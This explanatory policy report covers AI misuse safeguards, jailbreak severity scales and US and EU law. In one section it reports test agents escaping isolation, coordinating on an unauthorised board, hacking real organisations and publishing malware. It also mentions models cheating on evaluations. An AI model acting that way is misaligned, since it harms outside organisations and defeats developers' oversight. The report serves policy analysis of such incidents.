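After Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, the user turned to virtual private networks, which hide a connection's origin, and tried to reach less restricted models. Claude's safeguard worked, but it may not have prevented anything, because another model could have helped the user.

When FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, it warned that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to the next (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Some products require no jailbreak. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as people planning violence. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, ASIS International reports. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its responses.

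Open-weight models make it easier still. No company sees the requests, so nobody can ban the account or notice a pattern.

A strong safeguard achieves more when the model it protects is further ahead of the alternatives. If a weaker model can do the job, the attacker can switch to it with little delay. If only the protected model can do it, the safeguard may stop the attack or delay it until other models catch up.

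Anthropic has kept some of these users under observation by moving suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can help them less. Investigators can then study the records of what these users do, which they couldn't if the users left for an open-weight model, but this only works until the users notice.

These safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. Claude's restrictions reportedly impeded researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. If a terrorist blocked by such a safeguard switches to an equally capable model, the public gains very little to offset the harm of hindering legitimate work.

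No single developer can prevent AI-assisted biological attacks alone. RAND (2026), the research organisation, argues that current protections are fragmented and that companies, agencies and governments need to share warning signs. Its researchers propose nine measures, including screening customers who order biological materials, managing access to sensitive AI systems and responding quickly to outbreaks. They expect that cutting off materials and information would stop a lone individual with few resources more easily than a state programme, which may respond only to higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. Several of the measures would work less well if the United States acted alone. A developer's good safeguard record is therefore evidence about how much that company contributes to the danger, but much weaker evidence about the total danger a government faces.

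### When the developer's own agents break in

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

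Anthropic disclosed similar failures at the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

Jailbreak tests could not have predicted these events. Misuse safeguards are designed to detect dangerous requests from users, but here the developer had set the task, and hacking was an expected part of the test. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. Preventing such incidents depends on how well staff isolate the test from the internet, what permissions they give the agents, and whether someone is monitoring the run and can stop it.

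Testing a public model's safeguards reveals little about what its developer's own agents are doing. FAR.AI tested OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol in the week that began on 13 July and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Testers had seen smaller signs of this behaviour before the launch. OpenAI acknowledges in its card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. AISI observed GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat in 12 per cent of its hacking evaluations, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15 per cent. During one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. These observations are closer to the problem at Hugging Face than any jailbreak score, because they concern what a model does when nobody is trying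 to misuse it.

A good misuse record may still be relevant, because a developer that spends heavily on classifiers may also be careful in its laboratories, and some monitoring tools serve both purposes. In Gray Swan's tracker, the three models whose chemical and biological scores are given above rank in the same order for cheating on ordinary tasks, at 0.8, 1.1 and 8.0 per cent. But these are only three models from two developers, and the rates describe finished products, so they cannot show whether an engineer has left a test environment connected to the internet.

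A government worried about a developer's internal conduct would learn more from its incident reports, an inspection of how it isolates its tests, and how long it takes to notice a problem than from its jailbreak results. In July, OpenAI took about a week to notice one. Its clean jailbreak results would have been a poor reason for officials not to investigate, because such results don't measure internal conduct.

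### Finding out whether safeguards reduce harm

Nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. This is weak evidence that safeguards work, because biological attacks were rare before safeguards existed. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, experienced laboratory specialists told Olvera that biological weapons are hard to make, aim or time, so people who want to do harm usually choose something else. If, to use an invented figure, a serious attack would happen on average once every 20 years without safeguards, the chance of five years passing without one would still be about 78 per cent.

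An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could ask volunteers to plan a harmless task that needs similar skills, giving one group only web search, a second group a model with its safeguards and a third group the same model without them. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which tools each volunteer had used. Suppose 10 per cent of the first group succeeded, 15 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third. The unguarded model would have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points over web search, and the safeguards would have removed 25 of those points. The task would be a fair substitute only if the safeguards treated it as dangerous, so the developer would need to extend its classifiers to cover it. GAO could have answered Anthropic's main objection by including just the web-search group.

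Such a study would still miss people who give up on one model and try another. To follow them, developers would have to compare records of the accounts they refuse or ban, as RAND proposes, while protecting users whom a classifier has flagged by mistake. Strong safeguards at a few leading companies would be worth a lot if most people stopped after one refusal, but if most moved to another company's model within a day, governments would do better to raise standards for the products with the weakest safeguards.

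Developers can also learn from changes to their safeguards. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it could have counted suspicious research efforts before and after the change and checked how far each one got. Making the change first for some randomly chosen accounts would separate its effect from that of other events that month. Anthropic would have to exclude the most dangerous requests from any such trial.

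Cybercrime is the easiest field in which to measure real harm, because attacks are frequent and victims often hire investigators. Those investigators could record which AI tools the attackers tried, which refused and what the attackers did next. The Cambridge researchers' work on Boko Haram shows that outsiders can learn something similar about terrorist groups. If attackers regularly abandoned plans after a refusal, or lost weeks using a weaker model, that would be direct evidence that safeguards reduce harm. So far developers have mostly published how many requests they blocked, which does not show what the attackers did afterward.

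## How serious a particular jailbreak is

Officials who hear of a new jailbreak rarely know whether any attacker has used it. They have to estimate what it would let someone do, and whether one finding can justify an order like the June directive depends largely on that estimate.

Governments can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be more of them. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they would do. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed to have broken Fable 5, and officials had no common scale on which to compare his claim with Amazon's. Anthropic wrote on 30 June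 that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

### Anthropic's draft scale

A few days later Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was developing the scale with its Project Glasswing partners, and on 30 June it had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

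A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
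- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

If capability gain is zero, the scorer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. The scorer may not lower that level but may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

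*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The ban on lowering a score gives little protection if a developer scores jailbreaks of its own model. A developer that wanted a low result could score capability gain low at the start, and an outsider would need to repeat the tests to challenge that score.

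The draft also allows a technique to score 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable if finding it would take a specialist months of work. But if the technique is easy to find, someone else may find it even if the first finder keeps it secret. The draft partly covers this by giving the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public.

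### The same output, years apart

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging tool that let attackers run their own code on a victim's servers. In two hypothetical cases set in December 2021, a jailbroken model finds the flaw before any other tool can, and Anthropic treats these jailbreaks as severe. In another case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner can now detect it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

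Log4Shell itself is still dangerous. The security company Wiz's database entry for the flaw, *GHSA-mf4f-j588-5xm8*, lists a score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Log4Shell's EPSS score was still about 98 per cent in February 2024, more than two years after its discovery, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. A CJS-0 rating therefore means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

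The 2021 cases also show why a scorer must be able to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, which could lower its total score even though Log4Shell is one of the most damaging flaws an attacker could discover. Anthropic counts a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

### The Forum's version

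In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but the publication could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write it. Anthropic helped found the Forum, and the three partners it named on 30 June are also members. The same companies were probably involved in both documents, so the similarity is weak evidence that the method is sound.

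| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | The Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | 4: matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work | 3: the model can do about as much as it could without safeguards |
| Breadth, renamed capability scope | 0 if the technique works on one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization, renamed ease of deployment | Higher if the model does more of the work | 0 if a skilled person must steer the model; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
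| Discoverability, renamed ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | 0 if finding it takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |
| If capability gain is zero | CJS-0 | The developer's ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
| Final result | Levels 0 to 4 | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each of the four components from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and discovery as likelihood, then combines the two groups. Anthropic had paired its axes in much the same way without giving the pairs those names.

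The highest score for capability gain has a different meaning in the Forum's version, and a developer can test for it fairly easily by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a copy without safeguards. But a jailbreak could remove every safeguard from a mediocre model and still give an attacker nothing new. The Forum avoids overrating such cases by letting capability gain limit the rest of the score. This should also stop a jailbreak with a very small gain from rating highly just because it is broad, easy and public.

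The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless or safe to ignore. Version 1.0 was provisional, with comments open until 21 December 2026, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum planned to test it on different jailbreaks.

### Two scores for Amazon's finding

Applying the Forum's components to Amazon's finding shows where Anthropic and the government disagreed. The scores below are illustrative and add up to a total out of 12. The official in the last column is hypothetical, but someone might reasonably have made the same assumptions in June.

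| Component | Anthropic's baseline | A cautious official's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| Result | No rating, because capability gain is zero | 6 out of 12 |

Three of the components are the same in both columns. The technique worked on several flaws but unlocked only one line of work, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe it as narrow. Katie Moussouris said the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts, so ease of deployment is low. The researchers found the technique within days, using questions that ordinary defenders might ask, but it was not public.

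In Anthropic's view, capability gain was zero because weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. The official assumes that the technique would also work on harder software where those models fail. Some outsiders also took the finding seriously. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes researchers at Amazon and several other companies as having apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Sources told reporters that the workaround unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. If they were right, capability gain and scope would both be 3, and the total would be 9.

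A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 would get no rating, even if it scored 3 on every other component. Raising only capability gain from 0 to 1 would give Amazon's finding a total of 5. The dispute therefore depends mostly on the capability gain score, and nobody has published the test that would determine it.

That number also depends on which tools count as the baseline. Five of the eight models that Anthropic said could reproduce the exploit were its own. A developer should not be able to excuse a jailbreak of a new model by pointing to weak safeguards on its older ones. Excluding Anthropic's models would not change this result, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also reproduce the exploit. But Anthropic did not specify in its post whether those three models did so in response to an ordinary request. If an attacker would have to jailbreak GPT-5.5 too, it was a less convenient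 substitute than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

The official and Anthropic could also disagree about whose gain matters. Anthropic gives its highest score for help useful to experts, but an official may worry more about thousands of novices who don't know how to use the free tools that experts use routinely. According to Mitchell, the draft also counts a jailbreak that greatly reduces the expertise, time or money needed for an attack, which partly addresses this concern. Anthropic lowers the score if many of the answers are wrong, because a novice could not tell which ones to use. It has published no success rates for Amazon's technique, so nobody outside the company can make that adjustment.

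Neither column shows how sure the scorer is, which matters because each CJS level is several times more serious than the last. Suppose each step multiplies the expected harm by five, and an official thinks a jailbreak has an 80 per cent chance of being CJS-0 and a 20 per cent chance of being CJS-3. Its expected harm is then about the same as that of a known CJS-2 jailbreak, but an official who looked only at the most likely level would ignore it. The best response is usually to run the missing test quickly, and a scorer could prompt this by reporting a probability for each plausible level.

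### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already use, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools improve. This makes the measure suitable for deciding whether to suspend one model, because a suspension achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of overwhelming a website with traffic, a service attackers can already buy on the black market. A jailbreak that provides the same service adds little unless the model can do it better.

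A scale with no baseline can give odd results. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier score, from a company that rewards people for finding AI flaws:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects covered + 0.3 × average quality of answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, covers two thirds of the subjects and produces answers of 80 per cent quality. It scores 6.95. By the same formula, a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject, but only on the most capable of the ten models, would score 6.65. The second jailbreak ranks lower because it affects only one model, even though an attacker might gain far more from it.

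The moving baseline has a different weakness. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns of "risk creep", in which many increases are each too small to trigger a response but add up to a large one. For example, the chance of a major attack might be 1 per cent a year, and developers might disregard any new model that raises it by less than a tenth. If ten models in turn each raise the chance by 9 per cent of its current level, it reaches about 2.4 per cent without any model crossing the limit. If increases were measured against the original 1 per cent, the second model would cross it.

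A single reckless release can also change the baseline against which other models' jailbreaks are scored. If a rival published a model with Fable 5's hacking skills and no safeguards, the scores for many Fable 5 jailbreaks could fall to zero. These scores would be accurate, because attackers would no longer need Fable 5. But the country would be in more danger, and officials who followed only the scores might think the problem had shrunk. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

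A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but the Forum saw problems with it as well. A developer that held to it could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and real threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also notes that an advanced cyber capability may later become commonplace defensive practice. Under a strict 2021 baseline, for example, helping a programmer find Log4Shell today would still count as dangerous.

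In June 2025, developers were already using different baselines to judge their models. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk before safeguards, though its draft scale for jailbreaks now uses a moving one. Meta looked for outcomes that were not possible with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Amazon looked for "material 'uplift'" beyond existing tools and public research. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the findings Amazon's researchers reported in 2026 would not have met Amazon's test for a dangerous model.

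Some developers added conditions that could slow the drift toward weaker safeguards. OpenAI could relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it publicly acknowledged the change, stayed more protective than the rival and confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. Google could adjust its security if a model was no more capable than other widely available models and those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Google's condition restricts it only after someone has traced harm to one of those models, which may be too late.

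A simple remedy would be to publish two scores for each jailbreak, one relative to the tools available now and one relative to those available on a fixed date. Officials could use the current score to decide whether restricting this model would reduce harm. If scores against the fixed date kept rising while current scores stayed low, the danger would be spreading across the industry, and suspending one developer's model would do little about it. The current baseline could also fall if regulators made the weakest developers improve their safeguards. Attackers would then have fewer substitutes, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 would become more serious, unless they already had copies of an equally capable open-weight model.

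### When a score should lead to action

Cybersecurity professionals have had about two decades to learn the limits of CVSS, a model for Anthropic's scale. CVSS gives software companies, customers and regulators a common way to describe how bad a flaw is. For years US government agencies also used its scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that using CVSS scores alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since replaced rules based on CVSS with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC takes into account factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and it produces a recommended action instead of a number.

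Jailbreak scores have a similar gap, because none of Anthropic's four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Yet the company's example of a jailbreak it would respond to most urgently was one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, so in practice it evidently needs information that its scale leaves out.

The consequences also depend on where a model runs. Resilient Cyber notes that the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. A single severity score for a jailbreak of a general-purpose model has to cover both uses. CVSS lets organisations adjust scores for their own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber says that most do not. Kumari reports that Microsoft would judge an incident by its results, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone.

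An official would therefore need to know more than a jailbreak's level. A CJS-4 jailbreak may need no government order if the developer can block it within two hours, while a CJS-2 jailbreak might justify a restriction if criminals are already using it and the developer can't or won't block it. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for this by counting the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise the level. But the draft ties the scale only to Anthropic's own response, which includes round-the-clock monitoring for reports and immediate countermeasures in the worst cases. The Forum's framework likewise helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Neither document sets a level at which a government should step in.

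A government could set a single cut-off, but that might repeat the earlier mistake with CVSS. A better rule would combine the severity level with evidence that the jailbreak has been used, how long the developer needs to fix it, and how a restriction would affect attackers. An equivalent of EPSS could estimate how likely a jailbreak is to be used, but EPSS relies on extensive records of real attacks, and there are no comparable public records for jailbreaks.

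### What independent scoring would settle

The missing trial of Amazon's technique on harder software could measure capability gain directly if an independent evaluator ran it on three systems: the best alternative that an attacker can easily use, the jailbroken model and the same model without safeguards. The share of the extra capability that the jailbreak unlocks is then:

(jailbroken model's successes − alternative's successes) ÷ (unguarded model's successes − alternative's successes)

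For example, the alternative might break into 4 of 20 difficult programs and the unguarded model into 15. If the jailbroken model breaks into 5, the jailbreak has unlocked 1 of the unguarded model's 11 extra successes, or 9 per cent, and a difference of one could easily be due to luck. If it breaks into 13, the jailbreak has unlocked 9 of the 11, or 82 per cent. CAISI could have run this test in June with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.

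Independent scorers would still disagree on some points. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 users of the software scale for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent gave a different severity rating from their first. Scoring jailbreaks is even harder because scorers must also judge what other models can do. They should publish the score for each component and the baseline they used, so that officials can see whether a disagreement is about test results or about which tools to count. Several people could also score the same jailbreak separately before comparing answers.

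Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It would prefer the work to move to a body with wider membership, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI or OWASP, whose own scoring system for AI flaws had reached version 0.8. The author has a stake in the choice as a founding member of that OWASP project. The project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

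Scorers cannot determine how much extra danger the public should accept, or whether a government should measure it relative to today or to some earlier date. The Forum acknowledged in its 2025 report that decisions about acceptable risk need public debate and cannot rest with developers alone. If a government made those choices in advance, officials could use an evaluator's score to determine within days whether a new jailbreak had crossed the limit. Without those choices, Anthropic and the government could have accepted the same test results in June and still disagreed about whether to suspend the model.

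## What weight current law gives to safeguards

Even if an independent evaluator had rated Amazon's finding as minor in June 2026, no federal rule would have required officials to act on the rating. US state laws passed since 2025 mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. European Union law gives safeguards more weight, but the European Commission can still act against a developer with good safeguards.

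### From immunity to no effect

Evidence of good safeguards could have any of five legal effects, listed here from the most protective to the least.

| Legal effect | What the developer gains | Closest example in AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nobody can hold it liable for the harm covered | SB 3444, a bill in Illinois |
| Rebuttable presumption of compliance | A court or regulator assumes that it met its duties until someone proves otherwise | EU harmonised standards, once they exist; a dropped version of California's SB 813 |
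| Condition for release | It may launch the model, with no promise about what happens later | The EU's Code of Practice, though the developer makes the first judgement |
| Mitigating factor | A smaller penalty if it breaks the law | EU fines and, less directly, state penalties that depend on a violation's severity |
| No effect | Nothing it can rely on | The US executive order of 2 June 2026 |

All but the last have precedents in other industries. The PREP Act, a US law of 2005, shields makers of emergency vaccines from most lawsuits, but not those over wilful misconduct. Texas courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard, unless the injured person shows that the standard was inadequate. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and regulators can still withdraw it afterwards.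 Federal sentencing guidelines reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme when an employee broke the law.

Under US product-liability law, as stated in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), compliance with a safety regulation is ordinarily evidence that a product was not defective, but it does not create a presumption. A jury may still find the product defective, because regulations often set only a minimum and can fall behind the technology. A product that violates a safety regulation is normally defective with respect to the risk that the regulation addresses. US courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a product, but they treat compliance much the same way in negligence suits.

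Protection from lawsuits is also separate from protection against government orders. Complete immunity from victims' claims would not have stopped the Commerce Department from suspending Fable 5, and a developer could still owe damages for a model that regulators had approved.

### Federal orders and agreements

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up voluntary testing of the most capable models. It directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber skills, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had a longer window, according to The Washington Times (2026), which relays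 reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed it and that OpenAI supported the order.

The classified test measures what a model can do, and the order does not mention safeguards. A developer with excellent classifiers therefore gets the same designation as a developer with none if their models are equally capable. Cooperating does not protect a developer either, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government (last section).

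Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes that the order imposes no licensing or preclearance. However, the order's disclaimer is narrower than many accounts suggest, because it only prevents officials from using the section on model testing as authority for a compulsory licence. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to suspend Fable 5. The suspension was hard to reconcile with the order's purpose, but it did not clearly violate the order's terms.

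The order's text also weakens one of the complaints officials made about Anthropic, that it released Fable 5 before the order's clearinghouse existed. The White House describes the clearinghouse as coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Model testing belongs to a separate voluntary framework, which agencies had 60 days to design. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, seven days into that period.

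The deadline for that framework was 1 August. The White House planned to keep its terms secret, so the public cannot tell whether a developer gains anything by taking part. Any assurance in it would also be hard to use in court, because the order behind it denies developers enforceable rights.

The September accord between Trump and the main AI companies is voluntary too. A company with an excellent report from an outside auditor could use it to try to persuade officials, but the accord would give the company no legal grounds to resist an order like the June directive.

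### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety law in the country, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, take much the same approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

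Lawmakers in two of these states first tried to make safety a condition for release. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that removed it. Under the laws that were enacted, a developer may release a model with weak safeguards if it describes its approach honestly and follows its own framework.

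California's legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But the law does not specify how robust a safeguard has to be.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an outside audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in January 2028. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, predates the governor's signature. Under that version, an auditor would examine whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would then have 30 days to publish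 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Such an audit could be entirely favourable even if no one had tried to jailbreak the model, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose one company promises 500 hours of outside red-teaming before each release but stops after 400, while another promises 50 hours and completes 60. The first has broken its framework and could face a penalty, although it tested its safeguards far more thoroughly, so it might have reason to promise less next time.

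The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The bill forbids either party to hold a financial interest in the other and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. Those rules remove the most direct conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. Illinois does not use the method of the Gujarat pollution experiment, in which the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund.

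Good safeguards could still reduce a penalty indirectly. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a developer whose classifiers had limited the damage could argue for a smaller one. However, the bill does not list safeguards as a factor, and the fines are small. The maximum in the signed law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Latham & Watkins, 2026). California's limit is $1 million, reduced from $10 million while SB 53 was before the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis.

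Careful testing may help a developer more when someone challenges its public claims. The Illinois bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California has a similar exemption. If a developer claimed that its safeguards would stop novices from getting help with a biological weapon, and a novice then got such help, the developer could use detailed test records to show that its claim had been reasonable. This would be much harder if it had barely tested the safeguards.

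Only the attorney general can enforce any of the three laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so victims cannot sue under them. But victims keep whatever claims they already had. Under the Illinois bill, a developer's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so a developer that passed every annual audit could still lose a negligence case.

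The strongest protection in the Illinois bill goes to developers that follow federal rules. If the state designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, a developer that complies with it counts as complying with the state law. To qualify, the federal document must cover incident reporting and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Trump's order of 2 June contains neither, so taking part in its voluntary testing would probably not qualify a developer for this protection.

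### Why the June jailbreak might fall outside these laws

The state laws cover only catastrophic risks, and their definition leaves out much of what worried officials in June. In the Illinois bill, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
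- carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who jailbreaks a model and directs it through a cyberattack step by step provides a kind of human oversight. On a literal reading of the law, that attack would not count, however much damage it did. A court might read the phrase differently, since "oversight" usually suggests someone trying to keep a system safe. But Amazon's researchers used several manual steps to get their test scripts, so a developer could plausibly argue that the law does not cover a finding like theirs at all.

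Developers would not have to report such a finding either. The bill requires them to notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has used would therefore not count as a critical safety incident.

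The bill also sets a baseline for measuring what a model adds to existing dangers. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website but not to a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's main defence in June, a comparison with weaker models, would not have qualified for this exclusion. The rule prevents developers from using one careless release to justify the next, a pattern the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. However, the law could also treat a model as dangerous even when restricting it would achieve nothing because attackers could use many other models instead.

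### What SB 813 gives an audited developer

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, came closest to giving safety evidence a defined legal effect. It allows the state to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Amendments reduced the effect their work would have on lawsuits as the bill progressed.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. The first version that dealt with AI would have given developers an affirmative defence: a developer could defeat an injury claim by proving that its model was certified when the injury happened. A later version replaced that defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators then removed the presumption too.

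The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is essentially the ordinary product-liability rule. An audited developer gets no immunity and no presumption in its favour, but its lawyers can cite the audit without having to argue that it is relevant. The clause does not mention the audit's result. An injured person could presumably use an unfavourable audit as evidence that the developer knew of a weakness.

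Developers will have to wait for this modest benefit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, and the clause applies only to audits under a standard identified through that process. Developers do not have to undergo an audit, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework.

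Late amendments also narrowed what an auditor would examine. An earlier text defined the audit as a check on whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final text, the audit covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that a developer has a procedure for handling jailbreak reports without testing how easy the model is to jailbreak. On 24 August legislators also dropped a proposed state commission and the instruction to develop minimum safety standards. In a letter, the software industry group BSA welcomed these changes and argued for impact assessments and risk management programmes over third-party audits.

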